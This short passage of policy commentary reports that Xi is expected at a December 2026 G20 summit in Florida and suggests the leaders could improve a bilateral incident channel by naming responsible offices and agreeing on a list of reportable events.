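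Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December (Interfax, *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 2026). According to AsiaOne, the issues left for that meeting are tariff cuts and the trade truce. The leaders could still improve the incident channel there, without reopening the dispute over chips, by naming the offices that will answer it and agreeing on an initial list of events that each side must report.
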